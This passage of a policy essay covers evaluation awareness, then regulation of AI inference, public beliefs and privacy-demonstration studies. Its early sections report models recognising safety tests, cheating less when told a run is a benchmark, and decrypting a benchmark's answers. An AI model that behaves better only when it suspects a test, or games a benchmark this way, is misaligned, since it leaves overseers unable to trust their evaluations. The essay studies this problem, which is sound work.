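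These figures also depend on elicitation. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. The writing style of the model in the transcript affected the answers too. A model might also answer dishonestly, and no method based on asking can rule that out.

The models also often mistook real sessions for tests. When six of them judged real coding sessions, they called them tests in about half their answers. On a set of actual tests, three of the strongest models gave that answer more than 83% of the time. The two experiments used different questions and models, so we can't subtract one figure from the other.

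A second method is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) grades such remarks by how confident they are, and counts even a hedged "this might be a test". The method misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that the lab Neo Research studied.

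The third method looks at a model's internal activity, and it supplies the latest published rates. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The 43% figure counts only those cases, so Mythos 5.2 may have suspected a test more often. cheema complains that the card barely addresses whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

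Other evidence on that question is mixed. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model talked about being tested much more than earlier models did, but found only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested.

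*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which newer models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single added line and calls the results very tentative.

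Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI offer a possible explanation in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment included both kinds of information, announcing a benchmark and identifying behaviour as what it measured.

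Their other main result was that all six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. A failed test can therefore mislead too. A developer who corrected for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is worse than it looks would have been wrong about these six.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise tests. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, and that before testing we think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After a pass, the probability that it is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises half of all tests, always behaves well on those, and still passes 20% of the rest. It then passes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 60% of the time, and the probability that a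 model is safe after a pass falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%.

Running more tests may not restore the lost confidence. If the model recognises a whole family of similar tests, a hundred passes provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed clear signs of recognising all three scenarios in a set of tests for extreme misconduct. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it would not report the full results because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment at all.

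Recognizing a test can also distort measurements of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A tester who missed this would have credited the model with better research skills than it had shown.

Tests of attribute inference are most vulnerable when they check what a model does unprompted. A model that recognises a privacy test might avoid linking anonymous records to names, then link them in ordinary work. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a score for how recognisable the test is. Readers would then know how much weight to give a pass, though the score wouldn't repair a compromised test.

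### Knowing when to stop

Critics can object that open-ended searching never finishes and takes time away from testing for known harms. Red-teamers spent a thousand hours on biological risks, and it would have been a mistake to use all of that time to search for unexpected inferences instead.

But testing for known harms often has a stopping point, which can free up some time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate it. Suppose testers want to know whether an assistant reveals a user's health in 1% of its replies or in 0.5%. If none of 458 independent prompts produces such a reply, the evidence favours the lower rate by ten to one, and testers who accept that standard can stop. If both rates were ten times lower, they would need about 4,600 prompts.

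For very rare harms, the calculation gives a different reason to stop. If the rate to be ruled out is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean results can't double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark. All these figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, which doesn't hold if the model recognises the test.

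Open-ended searching is also more likely to be useful than its critics suggest. A single reproduced success largely settles whether an unexpected inference is possible, although a team learns little from a month of searching that finds nothing. If the checking procedure would wrongly confirm an impossible inference only 5% of the time, one confirmed case multiplies the odds that the inference is possible by up to 20.

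A team can decide when to stop searching by estimating the chance that its next find will be a new kind. Statisticians estimate this by dividing the number of kinds found exactly once by the total number of finds. If a team has made 200 finds and 10 kinds appear exactly once, the chance is about 5%. If only two kinds appear exactly once after 400 finds, the chance is down to 0.5%, and the team can reasonably stop.

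This estimate, like the comparison of two lists, covers only what that team's method can find. A developer could set aside a fixed share of its testing time for this search, perhaps a tenth, and use the rule to decide when to switch to different testers, data or software. It would spend the rest of the time testing for known harms, and would add a newly found inference to those harms only if it were serious enough.

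## Informing the public and its regulators

Developers decide which tests to run and how much of the results to publish. Outsiders can press developers to look for inferences they missed, but only if someone outside suspects those inferences are possible. People's beliefs about AI could therefore affect oversight when they complain, sue, vote or lobby for new rules, and when regulators choose what to investigate.

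### From a belief to a decision

People can complain about an inference only if they notice it, and usually they see only a consequence. The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* mentions a case from a report by Connecticut's attorney general, in which a cremation service targeted ads at a resident who had just finished chemotherapy. Most people would notice such an ad, but a higher insurance quote based on the same inference would look like any other quote. Underestimating what AI systems can infer probably reduces complaints, but nobody seems to have tested whether people with more accurate beliefs complain more often, or about the right things.

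Ordinary people's mistakes about what AI can infer may matter less if specialists complain on their behalf. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, whose software analysed job applicants' faces in recorded interviews. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it added little to what the software could predict from applicants' words. The complaint may have hastened the decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

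The link from beliefs to votes is mostly conjecture. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public's predictions, raises the possibility that governments will underinvest in long-term safety because people think transformative AI is unlikely. The survey measured the predictions but not their effect on votes or government budgets.

Regulators have responded to news of an AI capability in at least one clear case, though it concerned hacking. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had advanced cybersecurity abilities. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) attributes the executive order to Mythos. If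 that is right, news of a capability changed government policy within about two months. But the developer announced this capability, and regulators who don't suspect that an AI system can make a particular inference have no reason to ask about it.

### Knowledge and opinion

Most surveys measure how people feel about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Neither question has a correct answer, so we can't learn from these majorities what people think AI can do.

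Other poll questions come closer to measuring how well people judge AI's abilities. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities of Americans expect AI to put their personal information at risk, but they could be thinking of hackers and leaks as easily as inference. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which suggests they used to underestimate its pace, if they remember their old expectations correctly.

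*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 US respondents said in May 2025 that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They are right, but "sometimes" could mean one reply in ten to one person and one in a thousand to another, and these two people should rely on a chatbot very differently.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of knowledge, asking 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy about facts to do with AI and automation. They found that people knew little. Like the Annenberg quiz on digital marketing, their test doesn't show how well people judge what AI systems can infer. No representative survey seems to score the public's beliefs about inference against known answers, so Wang and colleagues' study of 240 participants remains the best evidence.

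### Whether information changes support for rules

Only a few experiments have tested whether learning about AI changes what policies people want, and most of them concern jobs. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), and a later one with Anil Menon, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) and Magistro and Lee-Whiting also gave people information about automation. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia instead exposed people directly to generative AI in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024).

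| Experiment | Participants | What they received | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, in Berkman Klein Center's summary | Three experiments | Information about workplace automation | No increase in support for preparing workers |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced's account | 2,440 US adults | A forecast that AI could replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast | Essentially none |
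| Arntz and colleagues | People in the US and Germany | Scientific findings about automation and jobs | Opposing effects, depending on earlier beliefs |
| Magistro and Lee-Whiting | People in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US | The costs and benefits of automation | Policy views relatively fixed |
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 UK working-age adults | Direct exposure to generative AI | More support for progressive social policy |

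Menon and Zhang came closest to testing the effect of information about AI's capabilities. Their participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace software engineers, teachers and nurses. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but of the forecast dates, only 2060 had a significant effect by itself. The researchers suggest that people found the more distant date easier to believe. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies barely changed.

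The experiment was big enough to rule out a large change in opinion but not a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a difference between two groups of that size has to be almost six percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment would probably have missed a shift of three points, which could decide a close vote.

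Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. Arntz and colleagues found that the same information reduced people's concerns about automation but moved their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before. If half the participants raise their support by ten points and the other half lower it by ten, the average effect is zero even though everyone's support has changed.

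After exposure to a chatbot, Haslberger and colleagues' participants became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk, yet they supported more progressive social policy. This suggests that a demonstration could change people's policy views without frightening them. But social policy isn't regulation of AI, and exposure to a chatbot differs from watching it deduce your illness.

Some evidence suggests a stronger effect. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which people supported regulation more after they learned about specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. But information about these risks describes a harm as well as an ability, so people may already have known what the system could do and changed their minds because they learned who gets hurt.

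No published experiment seems to have shown people a correct inference by an AI system and then measured their support for regulating inference. Such an experiment would need a control group that was given a description of the same harm but no demonstration, because otherwise any change in support could come from learning about the harm.

### Which rules people choose

The main objection to worrying about these errors is that people already want regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. Someone who greatly overestimates AI can support a new law as firmly as someone who judges it well. Because support is already so high, better information could raise it only slightly.

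Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, even after accounting for age, education and income. People who saw AI as a high risk also supported it more. These are correlations, and people who already want regulation may read more about AI.

In their main experiment, people chose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The differences for source and scope were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, so beliefs about AI seem to affect the kind of regulation people want as well as the amount.

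"Strengthening people's safety against AI harms" is such a general aim that two people who agree on it may want different laws. Someone who thinks that phones secretly record conversations will want limits on microphones, while someone who thinks that companies infer interests from browsing will want limits on profiling. A legislator would count both as supporters of the aim, but a microphone law would do almost nothing to limit what companies infer from browsing.

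This suggests that accuracy affects which rules people choose more than how many they want. But accurate beliefs alone don't determine that choice. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 US adults how fair it was for car insurers and lenders each to use 16 types of personal data, from speeding tickets to grocery purchases. She told them that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every type helped predict insurance claims or missed loan repayments. People still judged some types fair to use and others unfair, and they often disagreed strongly about the rest.

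Their explanations reflect both values and beliefs. Some objected that a category lumped together people who didn't deserve the same treatment, and others that the data had no logical connection to the outcome. The second objection is partly about what a system can infer, since many real correlations have no obvious explanation. A person who learned why grocery purchases predict missed payments might drop that objection, or might decide that insurers and lenders should never see grocery data. Better information could therefore lead people to prefer either looser or stricter rules.

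Researchers could test this question fairly directly. They could show a random half of participants what a system can and can't infer from ordinary messages, then ask all participants to divide a fixed enforcement budget among limits on collecting data, limits on using inferences, and action against false advertising. Fixing the budget would separate participants' preferences among these rules from a general desire for more rules.

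### Products that promise too much

Oversight also fails when people believe a product has abilities it lacks. Companies waste money on the product, and its mistakes harm the people it is used to assess. The Record reports that data brokers, which collect and sell information about people, sell inaccurate inferences to advertisers and insurers. Arielle Garcia, a former advertising executive, asked to see her records and found that a large broker had described her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry.

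Brokers have an incentive to profile people inaccurately because, as Garcia explains, they can make more money from someone who appears in more categories. Garcia has seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. Nico Neumann, who has measured the quality of such profiles, said that those based on web tracking are sometimes barely better than chance and had not improved in eight years. The article is from about 2024, its examples come mostly from critics of the industry, and it doesn't give an overall error rate. Location data is an important exception in the article, having been accurate enough to expose visits to reproductive health clinics and a priest's private life.

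A more basic problem with emotion recognition is that faces don't show emotions reliably. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. Software that measures a scowl perfectly can therefore still be wrong about what the person feels.

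Suppose that 5% of employees in a meeting are angry, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 10% of everyone else does too. (All three figures are made up.) The probability that someone who scowls is angry is then:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.11 ≈ 14%

A manager who trusted the software would be wrong about six of every seven people it flagged. Better cameras wouldn't help, because the error comes from the weak link between scowling and anger. A system that also used what people had said and what had just happened in the meeting might do much better, so the evidence about faces doesn't show that AI can never infer emotions.

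The same arithmetic applies to claims to detect dishonesty. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council's 2003 review, describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. Any software that screens a large group for rare liars likewise needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful.

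Software marketed as judging character can be influenced by details unrelated to character. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a product that scored job applicants' personalities from video. The scores changed when an applicant wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. If people believe these scores, employers might reject good applicants, and applicants might buy things just to raise their scores.

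A product like this can do harm even if it doesn't work. Employees who think a camera can read their honesty may hide normal reactions or avoid disagreeing with their manager. A regulator who also overestimates the product might treat it as a powerful invasion of privacy and require consent, when it would be more useful to stop the seller from making false claims. The Federal Trade Commission took the second approach with Cox Media's supposed listening service.

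### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the systems' limited reliability, their failure to generalise well across cultures and situations, and the power employers and schools have over the people they would be judging. The concern about power would still apply if the technology became accurate.

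The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. An employer that used a chatbot to infer distress from the wording of employees' messages would fall outside the ban, though other laws might apply. The ban therefore covers faces, where the evidence for reliable inference is weak, but not written text, from which language models can infer a good deal. The guidelines also allow a call centre to analyse its customers' emotions, but not its employees'.

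The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some labelling of lawfully acquired data. It bars authorities from using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Uses of emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban count as high-risk and bring extra duties. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

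The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and since August 2 of that year national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Several member states were late in naming the responsible authorities, and authorities seem to have published no fines for emotion recognition under the Act so far. Companies may have complied, authorities may not have looked, or investigations may still be under way. Regulators can also act under data protection law, as Hungary's did in 2022 when it fined a bank that had analysed the emotions in customers' calls.

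### What overseers can find out for themselves

The easiest source of information for a regulator is the developer's own published tests. They are detailed for the harms the developer takes most seriously, but they can omit a capability that is obvious to users a day after release, as OpenAI's system card for o3 did.

Regulators don't need a developer's permission to test a model that is already public. Lermen and colleagues' search agent cost one to four dollars per profile, so an agency could test 1,000 profiles for $1,000 to $4,000. It would spend far more on staff and on finding people who agree to let it check the answers. Even so, the cost doesn't justify relying entirely on a company's own account. But such a test can't cover unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

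Legal powers can fill some of that gap. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate the models itself. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But officials, like red-teamers, can miss an inference they didn't think to look for.

Incident reports could alert regulators to problems they hadn't imagined, if companies had to file them for the right events. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the Act would not have required a report about a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the platform isn't critical infrastructure, nobody damaged physical property, and there was no known violation of fundamental rights that was serious enough. The European Commission has recognised that the Act's definition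 of a reportable incident suits AI systems better than the models behind them. Most harmful inferences would be even harder to fit into that definition, because they break nothing and the company may not know they happened.

People can also ask companies for the data held about them, as Garcia did. If a regulator collected a few hundred such responses and asked each person which entries were true, it could estimate a broker's error rate. It would have to choose the people at random, since volunteers may be people who already suspect mistakes. The method works only for inferences that a company has stored.

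### The unpublished American framework

The US government has arranged to examine some models before release, but it has kept the rules secret. The June executive order called for a voluntary framework and stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing. On June 26, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

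Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare. Conner argues that a company can't freely refuse a request from a government that has just withdrawn a competitor's product. That seems right about the pressure on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that every future release will need approval, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, so the two pieces are one person's analysis.

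The administration reportedly finished the framework around August 1. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act that month and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. In an October 30 letter, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws keep secret, and for internal deliberations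 and legal advice.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. These reasons don't obviously justify withholding which models the framework covers or what legal authority it rests on. Protect Democracy had asked for records about that authority.

It also matters who runs the tests. The order has the National Security Agency run classified tests to decide which models the framework covers, with the civilian standards agency NIST in a supporting role. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a centre within NIST should lead instead, because it evaluates models under public agreements. An intelligence agency may well be better at judging cyberattacks, but it has less reason to check whether a chatbot can infer an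 illness from a hotel booking, and the public can't find out whether anyone has asked the agency to check.

Officials may therefore be learning a good deal from these tests about what models can do, while voters learn nothing from them. The government could narrow that gap without releasing any test questions. For each model, it could publish the kinds of ability it tested, the version and date, and roughly how hard the testers tried. Outsiders could then at least see whether the government had tested the model's ability to infer things about people and, if it hadn't, test that themselves.

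## Correcting what people believe

Publishing what a model can infer helps only the people who read about it. Researchers have also tried to correct people's beliefs directly, often by showing them what a system infers from their own data. Most of these studies report encouraging results, but they define success differently, and it is easy to confuse five outcomes:

1. People get better at telling which inferences a system can make.
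2. They become more concerned about inference.
3. They say they will behave differently.
4. They do behave differently.
5. Systems can infer less about them as a result.

A study can make people more concerned about what AI systems can infer without making them better at judging which comments to post. People may also reword a message without removing the clue that allows the inference, as Wang and colleagues' participants usually did.

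A lesson may protect few people even if most of them say they will act on it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 57 out of 100 people say they will think more carefully about what they post (roughly the share in one of the studies below), that half of those people reword their posts (a made-up figure), and that 28% of their rewrites work, as in Wang and colleagues' survey. The lesson then protects about eight people out of 100.

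### Six attempts

Four of the studies showed people an AI system's guesses about them. Radway and colleagues built PRIVA-SEE, a phone app that passes a user's contacts, calendar, location and photos to language models and displays five inferences. *The Neighborhood* (Yu, Simón and Wilson) had people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network, then offered them a profile written by GPT-4o. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) gave people an app that checked their photos for location clues. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) showed people what GPT-4o guesses about them from their name alone.

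The other two taught without using anyone's personal data. Kröger and colleagues showed a short video about inferences from voice recordings, and Warshaw and colleagues gave a lesson after each interview.

| Study | What people received | Participants | Control group | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radway and colleagues | Five inferences from their own phone | 465 US adults | None | Comfort with granting permissions before and after, stated intentions |
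| Yu and colleagues | A profile based on their activity on a simulated network | 262, of whom 218 got a profile | None | Concern, stated intentions |
| Ma and colleagues | A photo-checking app for two weeks | 19 social media users | None | Surprise and intentions, in interviews |
| Staufer and Morehouse | Guesses based on their name | 303 EU residents | None | Emotional reactions, wish to erase or correct data |
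| Kröger and colleagues | A video of under two minutes | 683 UK adults | Partial | Concern, interest in using voice assistants |
| Warshaw and colleagues | A one-to-one lesson | 21 US adults | None | Explanations of inference before and after |

Only Warshaw and colleagues set out to assess people's understanding both before and after teaching. Their lesson used real examples of inferences that companies can and can't make, so it could in principle have reduced false alarms as well as misses. But the researchers revised the lesson over four rounds, some with as few as two participants, and their paper deals mainly with the interviews, so it is hard to tell how well the teaching worked.

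### How good the demonstrations were

A demonstration can correct people's beliefs only if it fairly represents what AI systems can do. The PRIVA-SEE app gave a somewhat selective picture. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favoured photos that looked revealing, such as screenshots and pictures from folders with names like "private" or "secret". Two open models, Llama 3.3 for text and a Llama 3.2 model for photos, then drafted inferences, and a final step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took less than three minutes on average.

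Participants rated 48.8% of these inferences as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate and the rest as neither. The most common mistake concerned income, partly because the models estimated that people earn about as much as their neighbours. The sample made this mistake more likely, since 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. In another case, the models inferred from photos of someone beside a horse that the user had a personal connection to one, but the person in the photos was the user's daughter.

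The app read many of its accurate results directly from people's data, so they weren't inferences in the strict sense. It told one person that they took medication for ADHD, which it had read in a calendar entry titled "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and it copied another person's insurance policy number from a photo of their card. Other results required deduction. For example, the app used a calendar entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound" to work out that someone was pregnant, and the user confirmed that it was their sister-in-law.

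This mixture seems to have affected what people learned. Asked at the end how the study had changed their attitude to sharing data, 21.5% of participants mentioned a better understanding of what their data contained, while only 14% mentioned a better understanding of what apps could infer from it. Someone who finds an old screenshot of a bank balance has learned something useful, but it won't help them predict what a chatbot can infer from a joke about laundry.

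Yu and colleagues' profiles had the same problem. GPT-4o saw the names, biographies and locations that people had typed into their accounts, so it could read some participants' regions without inferring them. Checked against the participants' records on the recruitment site, the model got gender right 78% of the time and age 43% of the time. The age score is hard to judge because the paper doesn't say how wide the age bands were. With ten-year bands, always guessing 25 to 34 would have been right for about 37% of the sample.

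In the name study, people chose three of 50 attributes, entered the true answers and then saw GPT-4o's guesses. The top guess was right 45% of the time. It was right for about 94% of the people who asked about their sex and 72% of those who asked about eye colour, but for none of the 47 who asked about height. Names explain much of this accuracy, which was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't.

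Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model wasn't just giving the most common answer, because it also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. That rules out the simplest kind of guessing, but blue eyes would still be a sensible guess for someone with a Swedish name. The 84% accuracy for sexual orientation is even less impressive, since always answering "heterosexual" might do as well.

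### Surprise and concern

Ma and colleagues found the most surprise, with 14 of their 19 participants not having expected the app to recognise places from such small clues. One had photographed some mountains and said, "I thought that all mountains should look the same", but the app named the city. Another had uploaded a picture of a lecture hall with the university's emblem in one corner and no readable name.

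Staufer and Morehouse's participants were much calmer. They felt neutral about 68.3% of the results and considered only 4% a violation of privacy. They had mostly asked about harmless attributes. In a separate survey, 155 people named phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions as the most worrying things a model could produce, but fewer than 3% of those who used the tool asked about their phone number or a medical condition. Many people may not have been surprised either, since only 4.5% of the 155 thought language models couldn't answer personal questions about them.

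Low concern is weak evidence of ignorance, because it could come from someone who has never thought about what AI systems can infer or from someone who expected the system's guess and doesn't mind it.

High concern is just as ambiguous, because someone who sees an app make wrong inferences about them could become more worried about AI and also think less of its abilities. Radway and colleagues found that participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the app had overestimated worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar might do with the mistake. An earlier study, which showed people their Google advertising profiles, had suggested instead that accurate guesses feel creepy and wrong ones come as a relief.

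PRIVA-SEE also asked participants, for each inference, whether they would be surprised if a person who looked at their data could make it, and whether they were surprised that an app could. If people judge AI by what a human could work out, the two answers should be closely related. An inference that surprises people only when an app makes it would suggest that they underestimate AI in particular. Radway and colleagues print both questions in an appendix but don't report the answers.

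### Whether people mean to share less

Before and after using PRIVA-SEE, participants rated how comfortable they would be with giving a social media app access to four kinds of data. Radway and colleagues report the changes as coefficients in a statistical model. We can convert these into the probability that a typical participant would be at least somewhat comfortable:

| Access to | Before | After |
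|---|---|---|
| Photos | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

Comfort fell for all four, and most for photos. The figures for contacts are the least reliable. Their standard errors are about a fiftieth the size of the others, even though the same people answered all four questions, so the software may have failed to fit the contacts model properly.

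In Radway and colleagues' study, comfort fell significantly more for photos, calendars and location among people whom the inferences had made uncomfortable. Perceived accuracy made no significant difference. The paper concludes that comfort fell most when people found the inferences both accurate and uncomfortable, but its figures clearly support only the link with discomfort. The app may have changed people's minds more by upsetting them than by convincing them that models are good at inference.

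In an optional final question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before.

Because everyone in the study saw inferences, we can't tell how far comfort would have fallen without them. Participants had just given an unfamiliar app their photos and contacts and read several notices about sensitive data. They then answered the same four questions as about half an hour earlier, and could fairly easily guess which way a privacy researcher would expect their answers to move. The sample may also be missing the most cautious people, since about half of those eligible didn't take part.

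The voice study shows how much a comparison group can matter. One group of 349 people rated their interest in using a voice assistant before and after the video, and another group of 334 rated it only after. Kröger and colleagues found a statistically significant but very small difference (effect size 0.086) between the first group's answers before the video and the second group's answers after it. Among the 151 people in the first group who were at least somewhat interested before the video, average interest fell from 3.97 to 3.20 out of 5, a large effect (0.590).

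These results are compatible, because people who never wanted a voice assistant can't lose much interest in one. But some of the people selected for their high first answers will have answered a little higher than usual, so their average would probably fall even without a video (regression to the mean). If this explained most of the drop, the people with low first answers should have become more interested. The group averages imply that the average for these other 198 people instead fell from about 1.33 to 1.28, so the video probably did put some people off, at least for the few minutes of the survey.

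The other stated intentions are harder to interpret. In Yu and colleagues' study, 56.7% agreed that, based on their experience with the study, they expected to think more carefully about their online actions, but people tend to agree with statements like that. Yu and colleagues also asked this question of the 44 people who had turned down a profile. The paper doesn't compare their answers with those of the 218 who saw one. That comparison would have been a rough check on whether the profile made any difference, though people who decline a profile may differ in other ways.

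Ten of Ma and colleagues' 19 participants said they intended to change how they took or shared photos. One already pointed the camera away from street names and bus stops. They said this in interviews with the team that built the app, and nobody checked what they posted afterwards.

### From intention to protection

An intention to protect one's privacy is more useful when it is easy to carry out. Refusing an app access to photos takes one tap, and the app can't infer anything from photos it never receives, so the user doesn't need to know which ones are revealing. Rewording a message so that it reveals less takes more skill. A demonstration about permissions could therefore protect people even if their beliefs remain quite inaccurate, as long as they can do without the features they give up.

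Well-timed warnings should also help. Radway and colleagues recommend that phones explain the risks when an app asks for access. A location request, for example, could come with a warning that the app will probably be able to work out where the user lives and works. They also suggest letting people preview possible inferences before they agree, preferably using a model that runs on the phone. People wouldn't have to remember a lesson from months earlier, but the warnings may lose their effect with repetition. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said that after too many warnings "they can become numbing".

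Ma and colleagues' app came closest to testing whether users were protected. It highlighted text in a photo, asked GPT-4 where the photo had been taken, and let the user blur, crop or cover the clues. It then analysed the edited photo to show the user whether the edit had worked. Over two weeks, it analysed 682 photos and flagged 54.7% of them as possibly revealing a location.

But the app asked the model only one plain question, so an investigator who used better instructions and web search could probably locate some of the 45.3% of photos that it cleared. Three participants said the app made them more comfortable with sharing. If they post more photos because its check is too lenient, they could end up with less privacy than if they had never used it.

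### What people may learn by mistake

The same app could also make people too suspicious. It flagged about 28% of all the photos only because they contained text, apparently treating any readable words as a possible leak. Someone who learned from it might cover a brand name on a T-shirt sold worldwide and leave a distinctive hillside in view.

Counting only hits would hide this. The rates from Wang and colleagues' survey, 48% hits and up to 32% false alarms, gave a d′ of 0.42. Suppose that a demonstration raises hits to 68% and false alarms to 52%:

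d′ after = z(0.68) − z(0.52) = 0.47 − 0.05 = 0.42

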